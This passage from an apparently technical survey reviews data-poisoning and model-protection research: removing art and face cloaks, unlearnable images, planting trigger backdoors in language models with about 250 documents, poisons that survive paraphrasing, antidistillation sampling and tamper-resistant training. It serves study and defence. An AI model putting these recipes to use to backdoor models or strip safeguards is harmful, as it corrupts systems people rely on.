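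According to Martin and colleagues, LightShed works against several protection tools because its network reconstructs an alteration by suppressing the picture's content and keeping what remains. This is possible because the patterns that Glaze and Nightshade leave are very regular. The method also works on pictures that have gone through more than one protection tool or were moderately processed afterwards.

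Reliable detection solves one of the problems that the Glaze team raised about IMPRESS, because a trainer who knows which pictures are protected can clean only those and leave the rest sharp. A large collector may not need to clean any pictures, since it can drop the protected ones. That would keep the artists' work out of training, as many of them want, but it would also prevent Nightshade from poisoning the model.

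The LightShed project shares its code only on request and only for research, which keeps it away from casual users, but they may not need it. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* (2026), ordinary image-editing models given only a simple text instruction removed protective alterations in eight case studies covering six schemes. They outperformed the specialised removal methods and left the pictures good enough for the trainer's purpose. The makers of a cloak can study LightShed and try to produce less regular alterations, but designing a faint alteration that survives every general-purpose image editor, including those released after the picture, is much harder.

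### Whether a higher cost is enough

Supporters of cloaking can answer that a breakable protection is good enough if it makes unauthorised training so troublesome that most people give up or ask permission. Nightshade's makers intended this kind of effect.

The argument is sound in principle, but few studies report the numbers needed to support it. Zhang and colleagues recommend that researchers measure how much extra data, computing, adaptation or querying a trainer needs to get a usable model, and not only whether the protection stops training altogether. For the art cloaks, the extra effort looks small. The best workaround in the human comparison used existing tools on 18 pictures per artist and required no change to the fine-tuning. Most of those tools were older than the cloaks they defeated.

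Sharing further reduces the work per user, because only the person who makes a model has to clean the photographs. The celebrity models that Hawkins and colleagues counted on Civitai averaged roughly 430 downloads each.

The extra effort could matter more when the target is a private individual. A former partner or classmate who wants fakes of one particular woman has to make a new model and may give up when the first attempt looks wrong. But that person probably has clean photographs of her, or can use a tool that needs no training. A cloak would deter only people with little patience, no clean photographs and no knowledge of the alternatives. Nobody has measured how many malicious trainers fit that description.

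The research teams working on faces and on art both also warn that a false sense of security can lead people to post pictures they would otherwise have kept private.

### Unlearnable pictures against two simple countermeasures

A network trained on unlearnable pictures can score poorly on a test and still have learned useful features. In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (2023), Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues trained networks on eleven altered versions of CIFAR-10, including some that members of the team had helped to invent. They then retrained only the final layer of each network on 5,000 clean pictures. If a network had learned only the planted marks, its features should have been no better than those of a network with random weights, which reached 36%.

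With the loss-raising noise of Fowl and colleagues, the network scored only 8% on clean pictures, but 70% after its final layer was retrained. It had evidently learned a good deal about the real content and connected it to the wrong labels. The loss-lowering noise of Huang, Ma and colleagues was much better at preventing the network from learning the real content. With that noise, the network scored only 40% after retraining, or 34% when all the pictures in a class shared the same noise.

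This matters for privacy, because a model may have learned information that its poor score doesn't reflect. It is less impressive as a way to get a working model. Training on 10,000 clean pictures alone gives about 84%, so a trainer who has them might do better that way.

The same team's second method, orthogonal projection, needs no clean pictures. It first trains a simple linear classifier on the altered pictures, because such a classifier tends to pick up the planted marks first. It then removes the ten patterns the classifier relies on, one for each class, from every picture, which in CIFAR-10 consists of 3,072 colour values. A network trains on what remains. The table compares this method's accuracy on clean pictures with that of adversarial training, which is much slower.

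| Alteration | No countermeasure | Adversarial training | Orthogonal projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | 87.2% | 90.2% |
| Loss-lowering noise, one pattern per class | 14.5% | 85.6% | 90.0% |
| Loss-lowering noise, one pattern per picture | 24.6% | 85.6% | 65.2% |
| Loss-raising noise | 8.0% | 85.3% | 14.7% |
| Noise designed to resist adversarial training | 26.9% | 87.1% | 25.8% |
| One changed pixel per class | 15.4% | 11.8% | 87.9% |
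| Changed pixel plus loss-lowering noise | 20.1% | 12.2% | 39.4% |

Projection removes a pattern that a whole class shares, but often fails when each picture has its own pattern. Adversarial training works against almost any faint noise, but not against a changed pixel, which can differ from the original by any amount. A trainer who tries both and keeps the better model gets at least 84% accuracy on ten of the eleven altered sets. The exception combines two kinds of alteration.

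*Robust Unlearnable Examples* introduced noise designed to resist adversarial training. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues overcame the noise by changing only some details of how they ran adversarial training.

### A few leaked originals

Adversarial training and projection both reduce accuracy somewhat. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *BridgePure*, avoided most of that loss with a method that assumes the trainer has a few clean pictures of the same kind and access to the protection tool. The clean pictures might be older posts, photographs that someone else took at a party, or snapshots from a gallery. The trainer runs them through the tool and trains a model to turn the protected versions back into the clean ones. That model can then clean protected pictures whose originals the trainer has never seen.

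Wang and colleagues tested nine kinds of alteration on CIFAR-10, where training on unprotected pictures gave 94.0% accuracy. Pictures cleaned using 500 leaked pairs gave over 93% for seven of the nine, and using 4,000 pairs gave at least 92.9% for all of them. On a set of photographs of 100 people, three kinds of protection had cut a recogniser's accuracy from 87.8% to between 1.7% and 3.2%. Cleaning with 500 pairs brought it back to 87.8% for two of them and 82.5% for the third. These figures are for the best of a few variants of the method, so they reflect what a trainer could achieve after some trial and error.

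The pairs helped much more than the clean pictures alone. On a harder, 100-class version of CIFAR, 500 pairs restored more accuracy than adding 4,000 clean pictures to the training set. A good cleaning model repairs nearly all the bad examples, while adding clean pictures only mixes a few good examples in with many bad ones.

The method also worked on Glaze 2.1. Wang and colleagues protected 20 paintings by one consenting artist and assumed that five or ten of the artist's other paintings had leaked. After cleaning, the imitations no longer showed the irregular patterns that Glaze had caused. However, Wang and colleagues show sample pictures from a single artist and did not ask human judges to rate them, so this is much weaker evidence than the comparison by human judges for the earlier version of Glaze.

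Someone who wants to copy one face often doesn't need this approach, because anyone with five clean portraits can train on those. Leaked pairs matter more when the trainer needs a large collection, such as an artist's portfolio or a specialised set of images, and has clean versions of only a small part of it.

Wang and colleagues suggest that protection services check that users own the pictures they upload. This would make pairs of original and protected pictures harder to obtain, but Glaze runs on the artist's computer, where such a check is difficult to enforce. A tool that only verified owners can use would also reach far fewer people.

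### Pretrained models ignore the shortcut

All these countermeasures require some effort, but fine-tuning an existing network can defeat unlearnable pictures without any countermeasure. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained two networks of the same kind on the same protected CIFAR-10 pictures. One started with random weights, while the other had already learned from ImageNet and had all its weights fine-tuned. When fine-tuned on unprotected pictures instead, the ImageNet network reached 84.1% accuracy.

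| Protection | Training from random weights | Fine-tuning a pretrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Loss-lowering noise | 16.4% | 61.8% |
| Noise designed to resist adversarial training | 15.2% | 74.5% |
| Noise designed to transfer between training methods | 10.7% | 82.7% |
| Directly generated label-revealing patterns | 13.5% | 54.2% |
| Noise designed as a game between protector and trainer | 13.3% | 23.2% |
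| BAIT, the repair proposed in the same paper | 10.2% | 14.4% |

The game-based noise looks like an exception, but it was not a dependable one. With a larger pretrained network, accuracy rose to 71.4%.

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the features a pretrained network already has. A network with random weights has no useful features, so the planted mark is the easiest thing to learn. A pretrained network already has features that separate animals from vehicles, so learning to connect those features to the labels is easy too. To test this explanation, the researchers replaced the pretrained layers one by one with random ones, and the protection grew stronger each time. They also tried designing three of the older kinds of noise on a pretrained surrogate. This helped somewhat for the noise designed to resist adversarial training, lowering accuracy from 74.5% to 56.1%, but hardly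 at all for the other two.

BAIT makes the mark override the real content. Suppose that $x^i$ is a picture from class $i$, $y^i$ is its correct label and $\delta^i$ is the mark for that class. The method solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x^i+\delta^j),y^j\big)\quad\text{where}\quad\theta\in\arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x^i+\delta^i),y^i\big),\qquad i\neq j.$$

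The right-hand part simulates the trainer, who fine-tunes on correctly labelled cats with the cat mark and dogs with the dog mark. The left-hand part then puts the dog mark on a cat and adjusts the mark until the network classifies the picture as a dog. A mark that passes this test determines the output even when the network can recognise what the picture shows. The program starts with classes that are easy to confuse and ends with the least similar ones. Without the later stages, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 23.7% instead of 14.4%.

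BAIT beat the older methods with every pretrained network in the main comparison, and it still worked after all but very heavy image compression. The protection was weaker on more realistic pictures. On a collection of 102 kinds of flowers, accuracy was still about 25%, which is far above guessing but below the 44% to 48% for the older methods.

Those results come from BAIT's makers, so they have the same weakness as the original tests of the methods that BAIT outperformed. All the pictures in a class share one mark, which is the kind that orthogonal projection removes best. A trainer with leaked pairs might also get around BAIT, since BridgePure used such pairs to restore accuracy for every kind of noise in its tests. BAIT also assumes that the protector can mark every class in the training set, but a woman who protects her own photographs controls only the pictures of herself.

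### What pretraining means for a malicious fine-tune

Fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model, but most of the evidence for unlearnable pictures comes from experiments that start with random weights. Those experiments are poor evidence that such data would spoil a malicious fine-tune. A network that scores 10% after training from scratch on protected pictures may score over 80% when training starts from a pretrained model.

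Better pretraining probably weakens the protection further. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned newer networks based on transformers, the design behind today's language models, the networks still reached over 90% accuracy with one kind of protected CIFAR-10. Large generators and language models, which a malicious trainer would choose, have learned from far more material than ImageNet contains.

Cloaks partly escape this objection because they target what a pretrained generator has already learned. Glaze, for example, changes what the generator computes from a picture. The makers' tests of Glaze and Anti-DreamBooth therefore started from pretrained generators, and they found large effects. But the protection depends on a particular generator's features, which helps explain why a different generator or a little cleaning can undo so much of it.

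The evidence for text is less clear. Li and colleagues tested only image classifiers, but TextCloak lowered the scores of pretrained language models. If those models mainly got worse at answering in the expected format, brief ordinary fine-tuning should restore most of the lost score. An outside team could test this with a few hundred clean examples.

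## Experiments with poisoned text and model outputs

Most research on poisoned text treats it as an attack. Its experiments are far larger than those on unlearnable text, so a protector who wants to poison language models can learn a lot from them. But an attacker usually wants a model that misbehaves only when triggered, while a protector wants it to fail at whatever the malicious trainer built it for.

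### How many documents a trigger needs

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch to measure how much poisoned text is needed to create a backdoor. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute collaborated on the study. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones trained on proportionally more text. Each poisoned document began normally, then contained a trigger phrase followed by several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write sensibly until the phrase appeared, then produce gibberish.

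The backdoor failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and worked at every size with 250, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, 0.1% would have been about 155,000 documents of the same length, while the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training text.

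The same rule held when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether this worked, and raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. More complex behaviour seems to need more poisoned examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) needed at least 750 to plant a hidden action in a software agent, and again the number mattered rather than the share.

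Larger models tend to learn bad behaviour faster. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on sets of 5,000 examples, of which at most 2% were harmful. Within a series, larger models generally became more harmful or biased than smaller ones after training on the same data. Google's Gemma-2 series showed the opposite trend, possibly because its smallest model was unusually easy to corrupt.

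One of the harmful sets consisted of helpful answers to dangerous requests, the kind of data a malicious trainer uses to remove refusals. The trainer's examples therefore become more effective as models grow, which makes protection harder.

### Planting a habit and destroying an ability

Souly and colleagues tested their backdoored fine-tuned models on standard benchmarks and found them about as capable as unpoisoned ones. An attacker needs the model to stay capable so that the backdoor goes unnoticed, but for someone using poison defensively, the same result would mean that the poison had failed to damage anything the malicious trainer cares about.

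Damaging a model's general ability takes far more poisoned text. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2-type models on web text mixed with random tokens. When a fifth of the data was noise, the model's loss on clean text rose by only about 1%. Simple classifiers built on its features averaged 71.3% accuracy across four tasks, compared with 71.2% for classifiers built on the model trained on clean text.

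In *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) describe existing attacks on overall accuracy as relatively ineffective against modern models, although carefully designed poison should do more damage than random noise. They also derive a threshold share of poisoned data below which an attack cannot steer a model to particular bad weights.

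An older experiment by Wan and colleagues, which Bowen and colleagues summarise, compared the two goals on three sizes of one language model. Poison that taught the model to read negative documents as positive worked 40% of the time on the smallest model and nearly always on the two larger ones. Poison meant to lower general performance damaged the largest model least. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but the result is consistent with the other results.

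Some arithmetic shows why the goals differ so much. Suppose that a training set contains $n$ poisoned and $m$ clean answers to the same kind of question. If nothing in the questions tells them apart, a model that fits the data well gives the bad answer with probability

$$\frac{n}{n+m}.$$

With 250 poisoned and 99,750 clean examples, that is 0.25%. If every poisoned question contains a trigger phrase and no clean question does, all the answers to questions with the phrase are bad, so the model should give the bad answer to those questions every time, however large $m$ is. It only needs enough poisoned examples to learn to associate the phrase with the bad answer. A reader's comment under *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* (2026), a blog post by Draganov, Dur and others, likewise argues that clean data counteracts a general shift in behaviour but not behaviour that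 depends on a rare phrase.

A protector mostly needs the general shift, because a malicious user will ask ordinary questions with no trigger in them. The protector could instead use the subject itself as the trigger, since every question about it contains certain words. Nightshade does much the same with images. But clean texts on the same subject weaken the effect, so the protector has to supply a fair share of all the training text about it. The results O'Brien and colleagues got with false documents are not encouraging.

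A narrow behaviour can still be useful as evidence. The method in *Winter Soldier* (2025) hides secret prompts and responses in a dataset so that its owner can later check whether a model was trained on it. Poisoning 0.003% of the training tokens was enough to mark a model with 360 million parameters. By the paper's calculation, the chance of a model giving the secret responses without having trained on the dataset was as low as one in $10^{14}$. This could help prove misuse afterwards, but it would not degrade the model.

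Souly and colleagues also found that continued training on clean text slowly weakened a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, so a trainer may be able to weaken a poison without knowing what it is. Anthropic, in its summary of the study, finds it somewhat reassuring that the trainer acts after the poisoner. In defensive poisoning, that order favors the malicious trainer over the protector.

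### A poison that survives paraphrasing

Inspection doesn't always help, though. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) built a poison that they could not remove even when they knew exactly how they had made it.

Researchers told a teacher model to love a particular person, country or religion, and to answer everyday questions briefly. They then deleted every answer in which a word filter or another language model found a reference to the target. What remained looked like a dataset of short answers. For example, one answer from the pro-British teacher was that 15 degrees Celsius is 59 degrees Fahrenheit. When the researchers trained other models on these answers and asked them to name their favourite country, leader or religion, the models often named the target, while models trained on clean short answers almost never did.

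The researchers tried 11 ways of cleaning the data. The table shows results averaged over four targets and two student models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini.

| Treatment of the poisoned data | Answers that name the target |
|---|---|
| Random removal of a tenth of the examples | 58% |
| Removal by a language model that knows the attack and the target | 51% |
| Paraphrasing of every answer by another language model | 36% |

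Draganov and colleagues call these reductions marginal. That is fair for the filter but not for paraphrasing, which removed more than a third of the effect on average and, for Stalin, cut the rate in GPT-4.1 from 33% to 8%. Still, the poison kept most of its strength after a complete rewrite, which makes it much more robust than the image cloaks. It also worked across model families and had a stronger effect on larger student models.

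A protector could not use this method as it stands. Nearly all the experiments used entirely poisoned data, and the strength of the effect depended on the share of poison. At 40% poison, 2,000 poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 with 6,000, as expected from the arithmetic above for a behaviour with no trigger. A malicious trainer who adds other data would therefore weaken the effect.

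The planted trait is also only an opinion. Nobody has shown that the same method can plant incompetence at a task or reluctance to help with harmful requests. Reluctance would be more natural to try, since the method already passes on attitudes, but the trainer's own examples of compliance would counteract it. Draganov and colleagues also don't know which features of the text produce the effect, and they concede in their blog post that nobody can predict how much poison a given goal requires.

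The poison can also be detected after training. When the researchers questioned the finished models directly, an automatic judge flagged abnormal behavior in every test of the standard version, compared with 30% of tests of an unpoisoned model. A trainer who gets that result can throw the data away without understanding the poison.

### Clean data that strengthens a poison

Mixing in clean data is the easiest countermeasure for a trainer to try, and it weakened most of the protections for images. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found a case where it strengthened the protection instead.

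Their main experiment used Qwen3-8B as both teacher and student. They told the teacher to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept 5,000 of its answers, all of which contained only numbers. A student trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, the student answered in German 72% of the time if the question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

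Extra training did not explain the change, because repeating the poisoned lists for the same number of steps produced no German. With the training set fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate was zero when the data was all clean or all poisoned, and peaked at 59% when 30% was poisoned.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression. Let $a$ be how strongly the student connects German with the task of continuing lists, and $b$ how strongly it connects German with the name Michael. Every poisoned example contains both, so fitting it requires only that

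$$a+b=1.$$

Many pairs of values satisfy this. According to the explanation, training prefers a solution that puts most of the weight on the task, so $b$ stays near zero. The test questions don't involve lists, so $a$ has no effect and the student answers in English. Adding clean examples, which contain the task without the name or the trait, forces $a=0$ and leaves $b=1$, so the name alone is then enough to produce the trait.

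The effect extends beyond numbers. After training on 600 outdated bird names, again with Michael as the trigger, Qwen3-8B answered 8% of prompts containing that name in a nineteenth-century manner. Adding 20,000 current bird names to the training data raised this to 72%. A small image classifier behaved similarly.

Clean data had this effect only when it resembled the poison and lacked the trigger. Unrelated instructions weakened the result, and the poison still needed a minimum number of examples. Testing a poison on its own can therefore badly underestimate its strength, which matters to anyone who screens datasets one at a time.

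The finding is of limited use to a protector because the strengthened behaviour appears only when the trigger is present. It also doesn't explain TextCloak's resistance to dilution, since TextCloak's tests used ordinary questions without a trigger.

### Choosing tokens that harm a student

Poisoned text usually makes up a small part of what a trainer collects, but a company that sells access to a model can poison every answer that a copier receives. The best-known method for this comes from Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*. (Anthropic's programming assistant Claude Code has used a different trick, fake tool definitions.)

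Antidistillation sampling favours tokens that are both likely under the teacher and harmful to a student. To estimate the harm, the company uses its stand-in student, which has weights $\theta_P$ and a loss of $\ell(\theta_P)$ on a set of problems. Suppose the teacher has written the text $c$ and could continue with token $x$. A student that trains on this token shifts its weights to make $x$ more likely:

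$$\theta_P^{+}=\theta_P+\eta\,\nabla\log p(x\mid c;\theta_P),$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. The harm done by the token is the resulting rise in loss,

$$\Delta(x)=\ell(\theta_P^{+})-\ell(\theta_P).$$

The teacher then draws its next token with a probability proportional to

$$p(x\mid c;\theta_T)^{1/\tau}\;e^{\lambda\Delta(x)}.$$

The first factor favours tokens to which the teacher, with weights $\theta_T$, assigns high probability. The temperature $\tau$ sets the baseline randomness. The second factor, weighted by $\lambda$, favours tokens that harm the student.

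In a made-up example with $\tau=1$, the teacher gives two candidate tokens probabilities of 60% and 40%. If $\lambda\Delta$ is 0 for the first and 1 for the second, the second token's weight grows from 0.40 to about 1.09, and its probability rises to 64%. A token to which the teacher gives almost no probability would still almost never appear.

Calculating $\Delta$ this way is hopelessly slow, because the company would have to run a training step and a full test for every token in the vocabulary, each time the teacher writes a word. Savani and colleagues found a shortcut. For small steps, $\Delta(x)$ is proportional to the inner product

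$$\big\langle\nabla\ell(\theta_P),\ \nabla\log p(x\mid c;\theta_P)\big\rangle.$$

An inner product is the same in either order. So instead of asking how training on $x$ changes the loss, the company can ask how a move towards higher loss changes the probability of $x$. It computes $\nabla\ell$ once, makes a copy of the stand-in that is slightly worse at the problems, and compares the two:

$$\widehat{\Delta}(x)=\frac{\log p(x\mid c;\theta_P+\epsilon\nabla\ell)-\log p(x\mid c;\theta_P)}{\epsilon}.$$

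Here $\epsilon$ is a small number. The tokens that would make a student worse are those to which the worsened copy assigns a higher probability than the original does. Running each copy once is enough to score every token in the vocabulary.

The teacher had 7 billion parameters, the stand-in was a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the student was a Llama model of about the same size. At one setting, the teacher still solved 70% of its maths problems, while a student trained on its answers did worse than it had before training. Adding randomness alone to the teacher's answers had the same effect on the student only once the teacher's accuracy had fallen to 20%.

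That is a large improvement over random damage, and it carried over to a student from another model family. But the poison is easy to notice. Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, show poisoned answers with broken grammar, nonsense words and looping text. A copier can filter such answers out, request new ones or have a small model flag them. Hartman and colleagues instead delete the sentences that most influence the rest of an answer, starting with those in which the teacher plans its next step or checks its work. Because they do this after the teacher has finished, the final result doesn't change. The deletions made students worse across several pairs of models, but they also remove sentences that an honest customer may need to follow the reasoning.

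### Reinforcement learning after the poison

Savani and colleagues, like Hartman and colleagues, tested the student right after it had copied the teacher. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) point out that a capable laboratory would keep training the student, in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*. In reinforcement learning, the student attempts many problems, a program checks the results, and training makes successful attempts more likely.

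Qwen students with half a billion parameters were trained on answers from a teacher three times their size, which were poisoned using antidistillation sampling at three strengths. The poisoning lowered the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86% relative to normal. At every strength, the student did worse than one trained on clean answers. After reinforcement learning, the students with low and medium poisoning had almost caught up with the unpoisoned one. They also did better than a model trained with reinforcement learning alone, so training on the poisoned answers had still helped.

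Only the strongest setting did lasting damage, which Javaheri and colleagues attribute to the student learning from a very bad teacher. They think even a 10% loss would probably be too much for a commercial product. If so, no setting they tested was both effective and commercially practical.

A rough calculation shows how a damaged student can recover. Suppose that poisoning has left it solving a given problem in only 10% of attempts. In 16 attempts, the chance of at least one success is

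$$1-0.9^{16}\approx 81\%,$$

and training can build on that success. The poison has made good answers rarer without removing them.

The experiment tested one defence on one very small student model, using mathematics problems, whose answers a program can check. A trainer can often check computer code too, by running it. The repair would be much harder for technical instructions, because their errors are harder to spot. It also takes more computing power and skill than plain fine-tuning, so it is a more realistic option for a rival company than for an amateur.

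For malicious fine-tuning, the bigger limitation is that the poison protects only the closed model's outputs. A closed model that refuses dangerous requests already gives a copier few harmful answers to train on. Poisoning its other answers might keep a copier from building a strong general model without safeguards, a risk that Savani and colleagues also mention, but it does nothing to stop someone who starts from a capable open-weight model.

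### When the protector runs the training

A company that fine-tunes its own model for customers has a much easier task, because it sees the data before training, can add its own examples, and can train the model further after using the customer's examples.

*Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (Kim and Lee, 2026) tests a defense against hidden backdoors. An attacker has poisoned 20% of a set of 52,000 instructions so that a secret trigger makes the model abusive or makes it refuse everything. The company training the model doesn't know the trigger. It plants four harmless backdoors, each linking a pair of letters to a string of random words and each taking up 1% of the data. This is meant to make the model represent all the triggers, including the attacker's, in a similar way.

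In a second stage, the company takes 128 clean examples, adds its own triggers to them, and trains the model to give the normal answer anyway. If the company's triggers and the attacker's share a representation, this should disable both.

The treatment greatly reduced the abusive behaviour. On Llama-2-7B, four kinds of trigger produced abuse in 84% to 96% of answers before the treatment and in no more than 1% afterwards. Ordinary training on the 128 clean examples left the rate at 80% or higher for three of the four. On Qwen3-8B, the treatment also nearly eliminated abuse, but the share of good answers to normal requests fell by 1 to 6 percentage points.

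Here the defender wants the model to work and uses poisoning against someone who secretly tampered with the data. A customer who openly wants a harmful model poses a different problem, closer to the one in *Data to Defense* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025). There, the training data contains harmful questions with compliant answers, and the company rewrites 5% of the ordinary examples to counteract them.

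GPT-4o rewrites an ordinary answer over several rounds, adding phrases from a list of more than 500 that suggest caution and responsibility. In each round, the program discards versions that have lost more than a tenth of their rated helpfulness. It keeps the three remaining versions that the model being trained predicts least well, and GPT-4o revises those again. Liu and colleagues reason that text the model predicts poorly contains something new to it, so training on that text should have more effect. For example, an answer about the uses of AI might gain a section on checking data for bias.

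The company can train the model on these examples before the harmful training, during it, or afterwards to repair the model. When Liu and colleagues did all three, the models gave responsible answers to every harmful test request. This result comes from the method's own developers, and a customer who knew about the rewriting might choose harmful examples that resist it. The company could then train the model again, since the model never leaves its servers.

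The developer of an open-weight model can act only at the first of the three stages. They have to finish the protective training before release and hope that it survives whatever the trainer does next.

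## Experiments on models altered before release

A developer who alters a model's weights before release doesn't need access to the malicious trainer's data. The developer does have to guess how that person will train the model, and must keep it working for everyone else.

### A poor starting point for harmful training

Pretrained weights are valuable because they are a good place to start training for almost any task. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, tried to make them a bad place to start for one chosen task. Suppose that a trainer has a set $D_n$ of $n$ examples of the harmful task and can try every fine-tuning procedure $f$ in a set $\mathcal{F}$. The head start that the released weights $\theta$ give over random weights $\theta^r$ is

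$$\mathcal{E}^{n}(\theta)=\max_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\mathcal{M}\big(f(\theta,D_n)\big)-\max_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\mathcal{M}\big(f(\theta^{r},D_n)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ measures performance on the harmful task. If the head start is zero or less, the trainer gains nothing by downloading the model.

The program repeatedly copies the model, fine-tunes the copy on the harmful task for a few steps, and adjusts the original's weights to make that fine-tuning less effective. It also keeps training the original on a task it should still be able to do. The researchers tried this on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using short professional biographies. The model was supposed to recognise a person's profession but not their gender, and the researchers had replaced all the pronouns with "they" to make gender harder to recognise.

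The simulated attacker could try 50 combinations of training settings. The protected model identified gender only about as well as a model with random weights, however many examples the attacker had, and it still recognised professions. A simpler method that skipped the simulated fine-tuning had no visible effect. Simulating 16 steps of fine-tuning was enough, even though the attacker trained for up to 1,000.

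This is a good result for a first attempt, but a model as small as BERT-tiny gives a trainer only a small head start to lose. Removing the head start that a large modern model provides would set the trainer back much more, but is probably much harder. The researchers also blocked and attacked the same task with data from the same collection, so the test doesn't show whether the protection extends to related tasks.

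Zheng and Yeh (2023), in *IMMA*, applied the idea to Stable Diffusion. Their method solves

$$\max_{\theta}\ L(x'_{I},c';\theta,\phi^{*})\quad\text{where}\quad\phi^{*}\in\arg\min_{\phi}L(x'_{A},c';\theta,\phi).$$

In the right-hand part, a simulated trainer learns the unwanted concept $c'$ from pictures $x'_A$ by adjusting the weights $\phi$, for example those of a LoRA. In the left-hand part, the developer changes the released weights $\theta$ so that the resulting model does badly on other pictures $x'_I$ of the same concept. This is the same two-level problem as in data poisoning, except that the protector alters the weights instead of the pictures. Compressing or cleaning the pictures therefore gives the trainer no obvious advantage.

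The main test used generators from which an earlier method had erased one kind of object, such as parachutes. After three passes of LoRA training, a classifier recognised the erased object in 45.5% of generated pictures, up from 1.3%. With IMMA, it recognised the object in only 2.2% of pictures after training. But the protected generators also got worse at drawing the other nine objects in the test, which the classifier recognised in 49.3% of pictures, down from 70.6%.

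IMMA was also weaker against the kind of training that people use to make fakes. Zheng and Yeh fine-tuned the generator on four to six photographs of one item, such as a car or a purse, and measured how much IMMA reduced the similarity between the generated pictures and the real item. By one measure, the reduction averaged 37% for a light method that learns only a new word, 28% for DreamBooth with LoRA, and 12% for ordinary DreamBooth. Under ordinary DreamBooth, the pictures of two of the ten items were more similar to the real items with IMMA than without it. They also retrained a generator from which nudity had been erased. Compared with the original Stable Diffusion, the retrained generator produced 60% less detectable nudity without IMMA and 80% less with it.

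A developer would want to block many concepts at once. Zheng and Yeh (2024), in *Multi-concept Model Immunization through Differentiable Model Merging*, simulate a separate fine-tune for each concept, merge the resulting models into one, and adjust the original weights to make the merged model worse. The method reduced similarity by about 41% on average across five groups of three concepts, compared with 26% for the better of two simple extensions of IMMA.

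Three concepts are very few compared with the number of people whose photographs a stranger might use. To block a private person's face, the developer would need to know who she is and have pictures of her. So this approach is better for blocking broad categories, such as nudity, or the styles of well-known artists than for protecting the victims of most sexual fakes.

*GIFT* (Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues, 2025) aims to reduce the damage to other pictures. It alternates between training the model on safe pictures and making the model worse at the harmful concept, partly by pushing its internal features for that concept towards random noise. Safe pictures stayed close in quality to those from the unprotected model, but the protection was somewhat weaker than IMMA's.

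In a test with Van Gogh's style, a generator protected only by erasing the style relearned it within 100 training steps. With GIFT, the generator produced nothing in the style until about step 600. It then began to produce pictures that resembled the training examples, but it still couldn't paint a new subject, such as a cat, in that style. The delay probably matters little to a hobbyist whose training run takes 15 minutes, but the failure to apply the style to new subjects would be an obstacle.

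All these image experiments used versions 1.4 and 1.5 of Stable Diffusion, which people can already download in unprotected form. Immunising a generator can help only if the generator is good enough that malicious trainers prefer it to an older, unprotected one.

### Training against simulated attacks

The best-known method of this kind for language models is TAR, which Tamirisa and colleagues published in 2024. Zloczower and colleagues give a general form that covers TAR and several similar methods:

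$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta)+\lambda R(\theta'),\qquad \theta'=\mathrm{SimAttack}(\theta;\mathcal{D}_h).$$

The first term keeps the released model safe and useful. $\theta'$ denotes the weights after a simulated attack with harmful data $\mathcal{D}_h$, and $R$ is large if the attack worked. TAR starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, then simulates different fine-tuning attacks, each several steps long, and checks the model at points along the way. Depending on the purpose, $R$ is low either when the attacked model still refuses or when it is as uncertain as possible about the hazardous subject.

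The simulated attack has to be short because the developer repeats it in every round of protective training. If each of 1,000 rounds includes an attack of 50 steps, the attacks alone take 50,000 steps. A real attacker who runs 500 steps trains ten times longer than any one simulated attack, with a hundredth of the steps that the developer needed for all of them.

In independent tests, Qi and colleagues attacked TAR and RepNoise. RepNoise pushes a language model's internal features for harmful text towards random noise. Changing the random seed, the training program, the schedule or the data was enough to overturn conclusions from the original tests. These changes require little skill, and a trainer might make some of them by accident.

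### Tying harmful learning to general damage

Self-destruction defences let the model learn the harmful behaviour but ruin its other abilities. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) presents one such method, SEAM, which works on the gradients, the directions in which training pushes the weights.

Let $g_h$ be the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and $g_c$ the gradient of the loss on harmless ones. The attacker takes a small step of size $\eta$ against $g_h$, which changes the harmless loss to approximately

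$$\mathcal{L}_c(\theta-\eta g_h)\approx\mathcal{L}_c(\theta)-\eta\,g_h^{\top}g_c.$$

If the two gradients point the same way, the step improves the model on both kinds of example. If they point in opposite directions, $g_h^{\top}g_c$ is negative and every step towards harmful answers makes the model worse at everything else. SEAM therefore trains the model on the loss

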